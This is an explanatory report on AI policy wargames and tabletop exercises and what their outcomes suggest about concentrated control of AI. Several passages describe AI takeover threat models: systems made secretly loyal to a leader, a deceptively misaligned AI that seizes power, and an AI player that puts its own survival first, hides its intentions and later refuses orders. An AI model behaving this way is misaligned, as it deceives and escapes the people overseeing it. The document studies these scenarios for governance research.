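# Who ends up in control in AI strategy games and tabletop exercises

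## What are these exercises, and what counts as concentrated control?

AI strategy games are exercises in which people act out the development of advanced artificial intelligence, playing presidents, ministers, company chiefs and, in some games, the AI system itself. Most last between two and four hours. The scenario opens in the near future. The players choose what their side does, the person running the game works out what happens next, and this repeats until time runs out or somebody builds an AI powerful enough to end the scenario. Universities, think tanks, government officials and AI companies play these games, mostly to teach or to rehearse a crisis. The games also provide some evidence, though it is uneven, about who might end up in control of the technology.

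Rulers and company chiefs have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and engineers, who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a leader could seize power once AI can do those people's work. The leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal to one person, plant hidden loyalties in systems that others then deploy, or keep the strongest tools for planning, persuasion and hacking within a small group. Forethought thinks such a seizure of power is possible even in established democracies, and more likely if one AI project gets far ahead of the rest.

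### Tabletop exercises, role-play games and wargames

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Emergency teams run the simplest kind, which the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines as an informal meeting where team members talk through their roles and responses in an emergency. Participants in these meetings don't have to oppose each other, whereas in a role-play game they play characters who pursue their own goals, often against each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the aim of role-play as acting out a situation realistically to see what future a set of strategies might produce. Wargames are the military form of role-play. The paper traces them to late eighteenth-century Prussia; in the original form two teams fought each other on a board, and later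 designers added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations.

In practice the labels overlap. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, class their own game, Intelligence Rising, as a tabletop exercise, though its players also take roles and compete. They sort games by size. A decision game takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt and answer questions about it, usually without affecting the story. A full-scale wargame runs for days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year to prepare. A tabletop exercise falls between the two. It has enough structure for choices to have consequences but is simple enough for one person to run.

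That person is the facilitator, who narrates events and rules on what the players' actions achieve. Game designers call this ruling adjudication, and it can rest on the facilitator's judgement, a written rule or dice. Some games give this job to a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate. Adjudication matters a lot to who ends up in control. If a government player announces that the state is taking over an AI company, the facilitator still has to decide whether the legislature, the courts and the company allow it.

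To explain why people should role-play rather than just ask experts to write down what they expect, Avin and colleagues cite the policy scholar Edward Parson. He held that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several parties reacting to one another, where nobody has a clear list of the options, and where large organisations may have to work together. They also cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Experts and novices alike did badly at forecasting the decisions when the researchers asked them to imagine themselves in the other side's place, while groups that acted out the roles with one another did much better. These results are encouraging, but the researchers could compare the forecasts with what the real parties decided, which nobody can yet do for a game about AI in the 2030s.

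### How Intelligence Rising began

In July 2017 Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge joined Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a three-player role-play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea without fixed rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of in the time available, and the facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator. A game usually ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

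By early 2020 the team had held more than 30 events, each with between 3 and 70 people. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, China preparing a city on Mars, and an AI of human-level generality. Informed sources put the chance that the AI was safe at between 25 and 75 per cent. Free play produced many such stories, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across them.

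To address this, the designers added more structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019. They fixed the number of teams at four, two states and two technology companies, and decided in advance which AI technologies the teams could discover. The first structured version had eight seats: the presidents and defence ministers of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. The game then moved online because of the pandemic. Testing of the online version started in April 2020, and the designers added conditions for a team to win and for everyone to lose. A game typically heads towards radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced level of AI in Intelligence Rising, which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or industry did.

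Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their 2025 article on 43 games of the online version, totaling almost 200 hours of play. For some of that play, the players were together in one room. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Existing groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies arranged the other 38. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

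The number of games and the attendance figures are firm counts, but the findings about what happened in play are less exact. The three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, filled in a report form after 17 of the 43 games. For the article, they reread their forms, listed the patterns they remembered and grouped them in a joint session. They therefore mostly report that something happened "in most games" or "in a few games", based on their impressions as experienced facilitators rather than a tally.

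### The AI 2027 exercises and RAND's crisis games

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. Its tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of that scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), so both countries now run the same system. AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports over 30 runs and lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists among the players. The AI Futures Project says about 25 exercises informed the scenario from which players now start, so the exercises and the forecast are not independent.

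In these games, one player acts as the AI, a role that doesn't exist in the four-team version of Intelligence Rising. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Adler's account of playing this role. Adler's first task was to roll dice, and the AI grew more capable with each half-hour round, which covered a few months in the story. The organisers' record of endings is a short paragraph listing various things that happen "sometimes", so much of the detail has to come from players' accounts of single games.

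The American research organisation RAND runs a different kind of exercise, called Day After AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; one common version is an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and play the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, the group debates what to recommend to the President, and then a second briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know and what they wished the government could do.

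In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later it emerges that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times with 50 players in total. They classed 17 as current or former government principals or staff and the other 33 as analysts from RAND or elsewhere. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario that bears more directly on control of the technology. In it, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for support.

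RAND has since widened the range of crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played members of a cabinet. The full series is much larger. In the newsletter of RAND's AGI centre in autumn 2025, Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives a total in the hundreds.

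In the National Security Council format, all the players are on the same side and advise a President whom nobody plays. Without rival teams, the game cannot show which country or company would win, but it can show how much authority over AI companies people in government roles want once they are frightened.

| Exercise and organiser | Years | Runs | Usual players | Seats | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
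| Intelligence Rising, early free-form play (CSER and partners) | 2017–2019 | Over 30 events by early 2020, nearly all free-form | 3 to 70, of varied backgrounds | Roles chosen game by game | List of topics that came up (Avin and colleagues) |
| Intelligence Rising, online version (same team) | September 2020 to July 2024 | 43 | Usually 8–12; 20–60 at conferences | US and Chinese governments, technology companies | Three facilitators' pooled reflections; report forms for 17 games (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) |
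| AI 2027 exercise (AI Futures Project) | Before and since the scenario's release in 2025 | Over 30 | 8–14 | Governments, AI companies, the AI itself | Short summary of endings; players' accounts |
| Day After AGI (RAND) | From about 2024–25 | 52 by autumn 2025, "hundreds" since | 10–16 officials, analysts and other experts | Often the US National Security Council | Reports on issues raised and capabilities wanted |
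| Day After exercises in Europe (RAND Europe and partners) | Report of July 2026 | 3 | 15–20 senior officials | Cabinet members | One joint report (Shamir and colleagues) |

One game on the edges of this group is *The Endgame*, a live role-play by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people at a time. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, its roles include venture investors as well as AI companies and the Chinese government.

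### Three levels of control

Concentrated control means that one person, organisation or state can decide how to use advanced AI and the others cannot stop it. A company with the best model in the world does not have concentrated control if its government can switch off the data centres. A government that can block every AI project but cannot build or direct one does not have it either.

Control can become concentrated at three levels. The lowest is inside a single lab or government, where one person or a small group takes charge. In Forethought's example, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds further loyal generations, until some of them run military equipment. Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, a published game kit, starts from a related premise in which a television comedian wins the US presidency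 on a promise to replace every government employee with AI. Most of the larger exercises are poorly suited to detecting this kind of takeover. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people typically play an entire government or company and agree on its moves, so a coup within the company will occur only if teammates turn on each other.

The middle level lies between a state and its companies, and power can move in either direction. A state may nationalise a company by taking ownership or command of it, or a company may grow beyond the state's control, as in those AI Futures Project games where inattentive governments end up "ceding power to the leading company". Gruetzemacher and colleagues at one point use "nationalisation" to include public-private partnerships, in which a state backs or directs an AI project and the company keeps some authority, but elsewhere they separate the two. A partnership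 is weaker evidence of concentrated control than a full takeover, because a company that keeps some authority may still be able to refuse the state.

At the top level, one state or bloc (a government team and its allied company teams) prevails over the rest of the world. This takes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to beat all rivals together. If several teams hold the most advanced AI, the ending is multipolar. Forethought warns that control at one level might also lead to control at another, because the leaders of a coup in the country at the front of AI development might go on to control the rest of the world.

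Control can be concentrated within a country but divided between countries. Suppose that, in an invented game, the American government takes over the country's only serious AI company, while China finishes with an equally strong system. Control of American AI is now concentrated in the government, but control is still divided between the two countries because each can block the other. A scorekeeper who recorded only which country won would write down a draw and miss the takeover. The result also wouldn't show whether the President alone directs the American system or has to persuade a cabinet first.

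Control by the AI itself is a separate ending. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. If it takes over, the team that built it loses along with everyone else and shouldn't be credited with control, even if it led the race until the last turn. Forethought describes how plotters could use a deceptively misaligned AI to seize power, hold it for a while, and then lose it to the AI. How a facilitator classifies such a game may depend on when the game stops. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll often decides whether the finished system is safe, so a team can reach RTAI ahead of every rival and still lose.

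## How do the rules decide who ends up in control?

Of the three main formats, Intelligence Rising has the most explicit rules, including written conditions for winning. Two government teams and two company teams play four to six rounds of about half an hour each, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce new players to the game.

### A round of Intelligence Rising

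Every team has a score for each of four resources. Hard power is military strength. Soft power is influence, which players use to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get laws passed. Teams use cyber power to hack each other and defend themselves. The fourth resource is budget, which they can spend on hiring researchers or raising their other scores.

In each round a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a research treaty to a missile strike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that this limit makes attention scarce. If the American team chooses a trade deal and a cyberattack, it can't also regulate Alphabet that round. At least one action has to be public. The team can keep the other secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it in private.

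All teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions together. This makes it hard for a government to control a company by reacting to it. If Alphabet starts a dangerous project, the American team won't find out before the results come in and can't respond until the next round, by which time Alphabet may have finished.

The facilitator settles many actions by rolling six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, one die gives a 33 per cent chance, two give 56 per cent, three give 70 per cent and four give 80 per cent. Luck can therefore make a strong team fail or a weak one succeed.

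Other results depend on the facilitator's judgement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator decided that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip factories.

Research is more structured than policy. The AI technologies form a "technology tree", in which a team has to complete earlier technologies before attempting later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues described, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it had put on a project.

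Success brings rewards that make the next success more likely. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of talent, a text-completion product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Under the one-die-per-unit rule, a team that goes from three units of talent to four raises its chance of success on the next project from 70 to 80 per cent, so an early leader tends to extend its lead.

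A team must also assign all its talent in every round, so a company that has promised to slow down must still give its researchers something to work on. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. As the companies advance, their products create "concerns", harms written into the game that players can try to reduce. A government team that only responds to these concerns will use its two actions to deal with harms from earlier technology while the companies develop more.

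### How a team wins

A team wins by holding a three-point lead over every other team in any one of the four resources for a full round, or by safely developing a transformative technology. Everyone loses if a shared score for global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

The two transformative technologies are at the top of the tree and correspond to RTAI. One is "AGI", which the game uses for a single system that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many separate AI services together do the work of one general system. Either wins the game for its developer if it turns out to be safe.

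The way the facilitator determines safety can therefore decide the game. Facilitators usually roll dice for it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed in how they decided how safe an advanced system was. A generous facilitator might give a well-prepared team a 90 per cent chance of a safe system, while a pessimistic one might give the same team 50 per cent. If teams made the same moves under both, the pessimistic facilitator would record far fewer victories and far more disasters.

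The conditions also give a team that is about to lose a reason to gamble. Suppose a rival will win next round unless the team completes its own AGI now. Winning is worth 1 to the team, a disaster for everyone is worth 0, and the rival's victory is worth some value *v* in between. Completing the AGI has an expected value of *s*, the chance that the system is safe. If the team tries and fails, the rival wins anyway and the team gets *v*, just as if it had not tried. So trying is better whenever *s* is greater than *v*.

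A player who thinks a rival's victory is half as good as their own should attempt AGI only if it is more likely than not to be safe. For a player who cares only about winning, *v* is zero, so they should attempt AGI if there is any chance it is safe. The written conditions somewhat encourage caring only about winning, since a team gets nothing for letting a rival win peacefully. Players can still decide that their president or chief executive would care about the rest of the world.

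### Winning with a lead in cyber power

In one online game, China started with 5 cyber points and the United States with 4. To see what China would need to win on cyber power, assume that neither company has more than 4 points and that each successful investment adds one.

| Situation | China | Highest rival | China's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4 | 1 | Play continues |
| China gains a point | 6 | 4 | 2 | Play continues |
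| China gains another | 7 | 4 | 3 | China wins if it keeps the lead for a full round |
| In that round, a rival gains a point | 7 | 5 | 2 | China's bid fails for now |
| In that round, a rival and China each gain a point | 8 | 5 | 3 | China wins |

China needs two more points. It could try for both in one round, but one attempt would have to be public, which would warn its rivals. To keep both attempts secret, China has to spread them over two rounds and then hold the lead for a third, which takes at least half of a four-to-six-round game. If the facilitator rolls three dice for each attempt and one success is enough, both attempts will succeed only about half the time.

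Blocking China takes fewer points. The rule compares China with whichever rival has the most cyber power, so one more point for the United States would cut the lead from three to two. Alphabet or Tencent could do the same by reaching 5. But the rule doesn't add rivals' points together, so if both companies went from 3 points to 4, China's lead would still be three.

The last row of the table shows why the American team might want to use both its actions on cyber power. If it gains one point while China also gains one, China's lead stays at three and China wins, but gaining two points would cut the lead to two. The American team could also attack China's networks to lower China's score, or bargain. In the game with these starting scores, the player running China gave up some cyber points to get American support for an agreement, and later pursued the lead again.

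In Intelligence Rising, a three-point lead counts as victory whatever the other scores are. Alphabet could win on budget alone while the American government still had an army that could seize its data centres, which would fall short of concentrated control. Safely developing RTAI is a better sign of control, although the facilitator still has to narrate what the winner does with the system and whether the others can resist. Anyone counting victories therefore needs to know which condition the winner met.

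### Nationalising a company and breaking agreements

The list of victory conditions doesn't include nationalisation. A government that takes over a company gains control at home but still needs a big enough lead or a safe RTAI to win.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list nationalisation among the actions that facilitators resolved in different ways. A facilitator could treat it as a single policy action and roll once. For more realism with an American team, the facilitator could add further checks, such as one for Congress and one for the courts. If each check had a 70 per cent chance of success, requiring three checks instead of one would cut the government's chance of nationalising a company from 70 per cent to about 34 per cent. The choice of procedure could change who controls American AI for the rest of the game, even if the players do exactly the same things.

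Agreements between teams are also open to interpretation. Teams can negotiate whatever they like, including a joint halt to some line of research. But because a team can keep its research allocation secret, it can also defect by secretly breaking an agreement. Other teams may have to use one of their two actions to look for defectors. Facilitators found it harder to follow the whole story in online games, where teams talked in parallel video chats and sent one another private messages.

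In 2023 the designers gave policy more structure by introducing a "policy tree" based on research into governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this tree from the 43 they analysed, so the state teams in those 43 games had to come up with their own regulations in the half hour available.

### The AI 2027 exercise

In the AI 2027 exercise that Adler played, with about a dozen participants, AI abilities grew on the schedule set out in the *AI 2027* forecast. Unlike players of Intelligence Rising, the participants didn't need to roll for each discovery, so they could put their effort into deciding who would command the AI, how far to trust it and whether to try to stop it.

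The schedule gives players little time to act. In the forecast, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, eight months after the exercise's original starting point in April. If a round covers two or three months, the players have three or four rounds before then. A President who spends the first round asking for briefings uses a quarter or more of that time. AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

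The starting position also affects who can take control. AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027, the last point in its scenario that it considers close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before a company has automated research engineering, but will consider extreme moves afterwards. So the American company starts with the best AI and most of its independence, and the American government has to decide during play whether to step in. No team starts with sole control, because China has the stolen weights.

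*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that begins in January 2028. By then a leading American company has an AI that can work as a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Each round covers one to three months and takes about 30 minutes. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone the participants don't, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Players are supposed to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want.

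This version divides the leading company into two roles, its leadership and its safety team. In Adler's game, different people played the President and the President's chief of staff. Giving each side its own role makes a struggle inside a company or government easier to play out. A chief executive can try to shut out the safety team, and the safety team can go to the press, which is also a role in the Montréal version.

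Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice to determine the AI's starting values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Another roll might give the AI the same values as humans. The AI player acts on the values rolled in each round and can make promises, ask for favours or hide its intentions. The other players don't necessarily know what the dice showed.

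In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll usually comes at the end, after the teams have decided how much safety work to do. In the AI 2027 exercise, the first roll comes before the human players act, and they then have to find out what sort of AI they are dealing with. A company that deploys an AI with bad values might keep control if its safety team notices in time, or lose control several rounds later without understanding why.

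Local hosts can change the format a lot. For a session in Munich, Parzival planned ten-minute rounds, each covering one month, starting in May 2027 (*AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*). The suggested roles included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Xi Jinping as individuals, along with *The New York Times* and a decentralised ecosystem of AI agents. Someone playing Altman may well think about Altman's own power, which a team playing "the leading company" might not. Results from a session like this are hard to combine with those from a four-hour game run by AI Futures Project.

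### RAND's crisis meetings

Smith and colleagues use RAND's Day After AGI exercises to find out what officials should prepare, and a game with a winner would not necessarily help with that. The researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with everything in advance.

In the National Security Council version, participants may disagree. For example, a player acting as Secretary of Commerce might defend companies against one acting as Secretary of War, but both advise the same President. Smith and colleagues ask only for light role-play, so participants represent their department's interests without having to imitate the current office-holder. In other runs, participants drop the government roles and draw on their own experience.

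After each of the two briefings, the group discusses courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared. In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the options included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. Participants don't have to accept any of these options, but they can start from the list, and they may be more likely to consider a forceful measure that is already on it.

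RAND prepares the scenario beforehand, including how the crisis worsens in the second briefing. If the participants respond to the first cyberattack by recommending that the government take command of every large data centre, they still learn, a week later in the story, that AI agents have spread through computer systems around the world. Nobody rolls dice to see whether the data-centre order worked, and nobody plays a company that could hide chips or sue. At the end, the facilitator asks the participants to look back on their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

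So the format can't show whether the government would succeed in using the powers participants want it to have. If ten out of ten groups recommended nationalising an AI company, that would be strong evidence of what people in those roles prefer, but the exercise would have produced no takeovers.

### Which outcomes are possible?

The three formats differ in the kinds of control that they can produce during play.

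| Outcome | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | RAND's National Security Council format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group takes over a company or government | Only if teammates turn on each other or the facilitator introduces it | Possible, especially when leaders and colleagues are separate roles | Not possible |
| A state takes over a company | Possible, if the facilitator rules that it succeeds | Possible | Participants can only recommend it |
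| A company escapes state control | Possible | Possible | Only if the scenario says so |
| One state or bloc prevails over the rest | Possible, and a single team can win outright | Possible | Not possible |
| Several teams hold the most advanced AI | Possible, but not a listed victory | Possible; two countries start with the same model | Only if the scenario says so |
| A misaligned AI takes control | Possible after a failed safety roll | Possible, and a player may be working towards it | Only if the scenario says so |

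The slides for Intelligence Rising list no joint victory. Teams can form an alliance or sign a treaty, and the game may run out of time with power still divided, but players who read the victory conditions literally will see that only one team can win, which might discourage them from sharing control. Players in the AI 2027 exercise are supposed to act realistically, so a President and a Chinese leader who settle for a stable division of power can both feel that they have done their jobs.

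The AI's role in the game also affects how humans can lose control. In Intelligence Rising, a single failed roll is enough. The loss can be more gradual in the AI 2027 exercise, where the AI player can help a company defeat its rivals, make itself indispensable to the President and only later refuse an order.

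## How often did one team end up in control in Intelligence Rising?

Nobody has published a count of how often one team ended up in control in Intelligence Rising. The best evidence is a study of 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published in *Futures*. It doesn't report how often games reached the most relevant ending, in which one team safely develops RTAI while its rivals have nothing comparable.

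### How the facilitators reached their findings

Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. These numbers add up to more than 43 because they ran ten of the games together. None of them saw half of the games, so a phrase like "in most games" combines three people's memories of largely different sets of games.

The report forms, which cover 17 of the games, had questions about the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, and about how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. The facilitators also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games.

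Each facilitator first answered three questions alone: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't facilitated, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers. They sorted the answers about storylines into 12 groups, including espionage, races between companies and slow government policy.

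None of the three questions was about who ended up in control. The 17 forms cover the final stage of those games, so they probably contain enough detail to classify the endings, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't publish a tally of them.

### How often the main outcomes occurred

The table lists the outcomes most relevant to control, with the frequencies in the facilitators' own words.

| Outcome | Frequency | Who would have control |
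|---|---|---|
| More than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn | "often" | Those teams between them, if every system is safe |
| A decisive strategic advantage ends the game before RTAI | "not frequent" | One team or bloc |
| Only one team reaches RTAI, and its system is safe | None given | That team, unless others can still stop it |
| States compete through companies that they fund or support | "most games" | State and company between them |
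| States compete directly, which often requires nationalisation | "a large minority" | Possibly each state at home, but partnerships count here too |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader from reaching RTAI | "quite a few games" | Depends on whether the attack works |
| Teams agree to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly | "few" | Shared, if nobody defects |

One game can belong in several rows, so the rows don't add up to 43. "Most games" means at least 22 and a minority means at most 21, but "often" could mean 15 games or 35. The same three people chose "often" for several teams reaching RTAI and "not frequent" for an early victory through a decisive advantage, so the first outcome was probably more common.

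A single team sometimes won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss games in which China won the race, though they don't say how many there were. In these games, they say, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. They also found that American companies had the better chance of reaching RTAI first when both governments stayed mostly out of AI development. Even then, the companies weren't guaranteed control, because China sometimes responded with force.

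Earlier promises can also limit what a winner can do. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. If China kept such an agreement, it would win the race without being able to decide everything for everyone else. The facilitators doubt that such an agreement would be easy to enforce once one side had RTAI.

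Many players objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to take lasting control of the future. The facilitators think these objections might reflect a realistic judgement about markets or players' difficulty imagining extreme outcomes. They cite the East India Company as a historical example of that kind of power. Players who rule out a corporate takeover are less likely to attempt one or prepare for one, regardless of how likely it really is.

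The only exact frequency the facilitators give is that no team ever delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost every game they explicitly offered the team the option to wait. Teams with RTAI within reach went ahead, and a dice roll determined whether the system was safe. Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. The facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they considered such caution less realistic.

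### Counting nationalisations

The "large minority" in the table refers to direct competition between states, not to the share of games in which a state took over a company. This competition often, but not always, required nationalisation, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues define broadly here to include public-private partnerships. Elsewhere they treat complete nationalisation separately and describe it as acceptable in China but not in the West.

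The number of full takeovers could therefore be much smaller than the phrase suggests. In a hypothetical case where states competed directly in 18 of the 43 games, 14 of those involved "nationalisation" in the broad sense, and half of the 14 were partnerships, only seven games would include a full takeover, or about one in six.

In American partnerships, the companies often kept the final decision on deploying RTAI, while the government kept the armed forces that could defend the companies. The Chinese version was closer to a complete takeover, and the facilitators found that it held up better when the end of the game became unstable.

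Formal takeovers are also a poor measure of state control in China. The players running the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu often sat together and planned their moves as one team, although the facilitator had introduced them separately. The government could then direct the company's research without using an action to nationalise it. Counting only nationalisations would miss those games, while counting partnerships as well would overstate the American government's control by including control that the companies had kept.

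### When several teams reach RTAI

The facilitators call several teams finishing together "winners take all", in contrast to the usual "winner takes all". The outcome was often worse for the teams than the name suggests, because each team rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if even one was unsafe. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, all of them would be safe 64 per cent of the time with two teams, 51 per cent with three and 41 per cent with four. A game with several teams at the top of the technology tree could easily end with none of them in control.

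If all the systems are safe, the ending is multipolar, but very few groups can still hold power. Suppose Alphabet, Tencent and the Chinese government all finish with safe RTAI. They would count as three holders, but if Tencent has been following the government's plans, only two groups decide how to use the three systems.

Everyone else depends on what those groups choose to do. Alphabet and China might each be able to stop the other from dominating the world, but a country such as Brazil could be unable to stop either. Within Alphabet, the chief executive might be able to overrule everyone else.

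The game has few seats partly because its designers think that only a few organisations matter much to the outcome. In the early free-form games, they tried adding other actors, but those that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its development had little to do and rarely changed the result much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that real AI development is similarly unequal. Talented researchers want to work with one another, so they gather at the leading laboratories, and only organisations with a lot of money or wealthy partners can pay for enough compute. Players who start with these advantages can share power among themselves without giving any to the rest of the world.

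### A game that China won

The online game in which China started with 5 cyber points ended with China dominating the world. The facilitator and several players wrote accounts of it soon afterwards, partly from memory, and one player warned that some events might be slightly out of order. The game may be one of the 43, but the published list identifies groups only by type, such as "student group" or "NGO".

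Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The person playing China had played before and spent heavily on secret moves from the first round. China rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the spending still brought recurring benefits that increased its cyber power. In public, China asked the United States and Alphabet to share their knowledge of AI and promised to be a responsible world power in return.

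Alphabet began by developing products and hiring researchers. Under pressure from both governments, it then moved towards safety research and advertised itself as a responsible company. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating what the players called the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they met. Under the agreement, the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, safety research would be public, and nearly all work on more capable AI would stop.

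The early agreement had no independent arbiter. It also didn't bind companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, so Alphabet and Tencent used their influence to press other companies to stop. At one point American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan, which halted the AI talks for that round until China backed down. In the rush to finish the text, the person playing China left out a line that would have committed China to stop hacking and give up a cyber point, and the American player signed without noticing.

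China then came close to winning through its lead in cyber power. To prevent this, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, even though this broke the agreement the Americans had sponsored. Alphabet, also worried that other companies would get to transformative AI first, went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. Its player had wanted to do this in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone found out. The American team had already used both its actions and couldn't respond that round.

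The world turned against the United States, riots and terrorism followed, and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, won the presidential election. China sent forces to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California. It also used 7 points of cyber power to damage Alphabet's servers and block an American military response. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of research talent.

In desperation, the American team offered to submit to China, but the dice roll failed and Congress didn't approve the offer. The team then backed Alphabet's attempt to build AGI, which failed. President Cotton ordered a nuclear attack on China's technology companies and cyber forces, but the cyber forces were already too widely spread to be destroyed. China and its coalition gained a decisive strategic advantage.

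China used this position to pursue Comprehensive AI Services and spent years checking the system's safety before deploying it fully. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe. China used it to secure communist rule over the world, while the United States was close to collapse.

In this game, one state, China, clearly gained concentrated control. It first built more cyber power than its rivals could counter, then used that lead to develop RTAI without having to race. One person played the whole Chinese government, so we can't tell from the game whether Xi Jinping alone or a wider group of party leaders would have held control.

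China's years of safety checks also seem to conflict with the facilitators' statement that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The game may not have been in their sample, or they may not have counted a delay made out of general caution, without any particular warning. Alphabet's attempt at AGI had failed and the American government was barely functioning, so China had much less to lose by waiting than a team on the final turn with a rival about to finish.

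### Results since the study

Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, has run the game since 2022. According to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), it held more than 20 games between November 2022 and April 2024, bringing the total to about 50. The list of 43 includes only 14 games from those months, so at least six are missing. The charity had also begun to train new facilitators, and a study of the original three facilitators would not include their games.

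Other missing games may have used the policy tree, which could change who ends up in control. Government players in the 43 games often struggled to invent effective rules, so the tree's existing ideas might help them act earlier and keep more authority over companies. The tree might equally help them nationalise companies sooner. There appear to be no published outcomes from games with the tree that would settle this.

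The designers have also been evaluating how the game affects participants. In June 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay said it had not yet formally published its findings. It was preparing a paper on how well the game communicates the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, and on how playing changes people's attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say a separate study using surveys and interviews is still to come. Their impression is that playing can greatly change what people believe about AI. Such a study could test that impression, but it wouldn't show how often players lost to China or beat it, because they can learn as much from either result.

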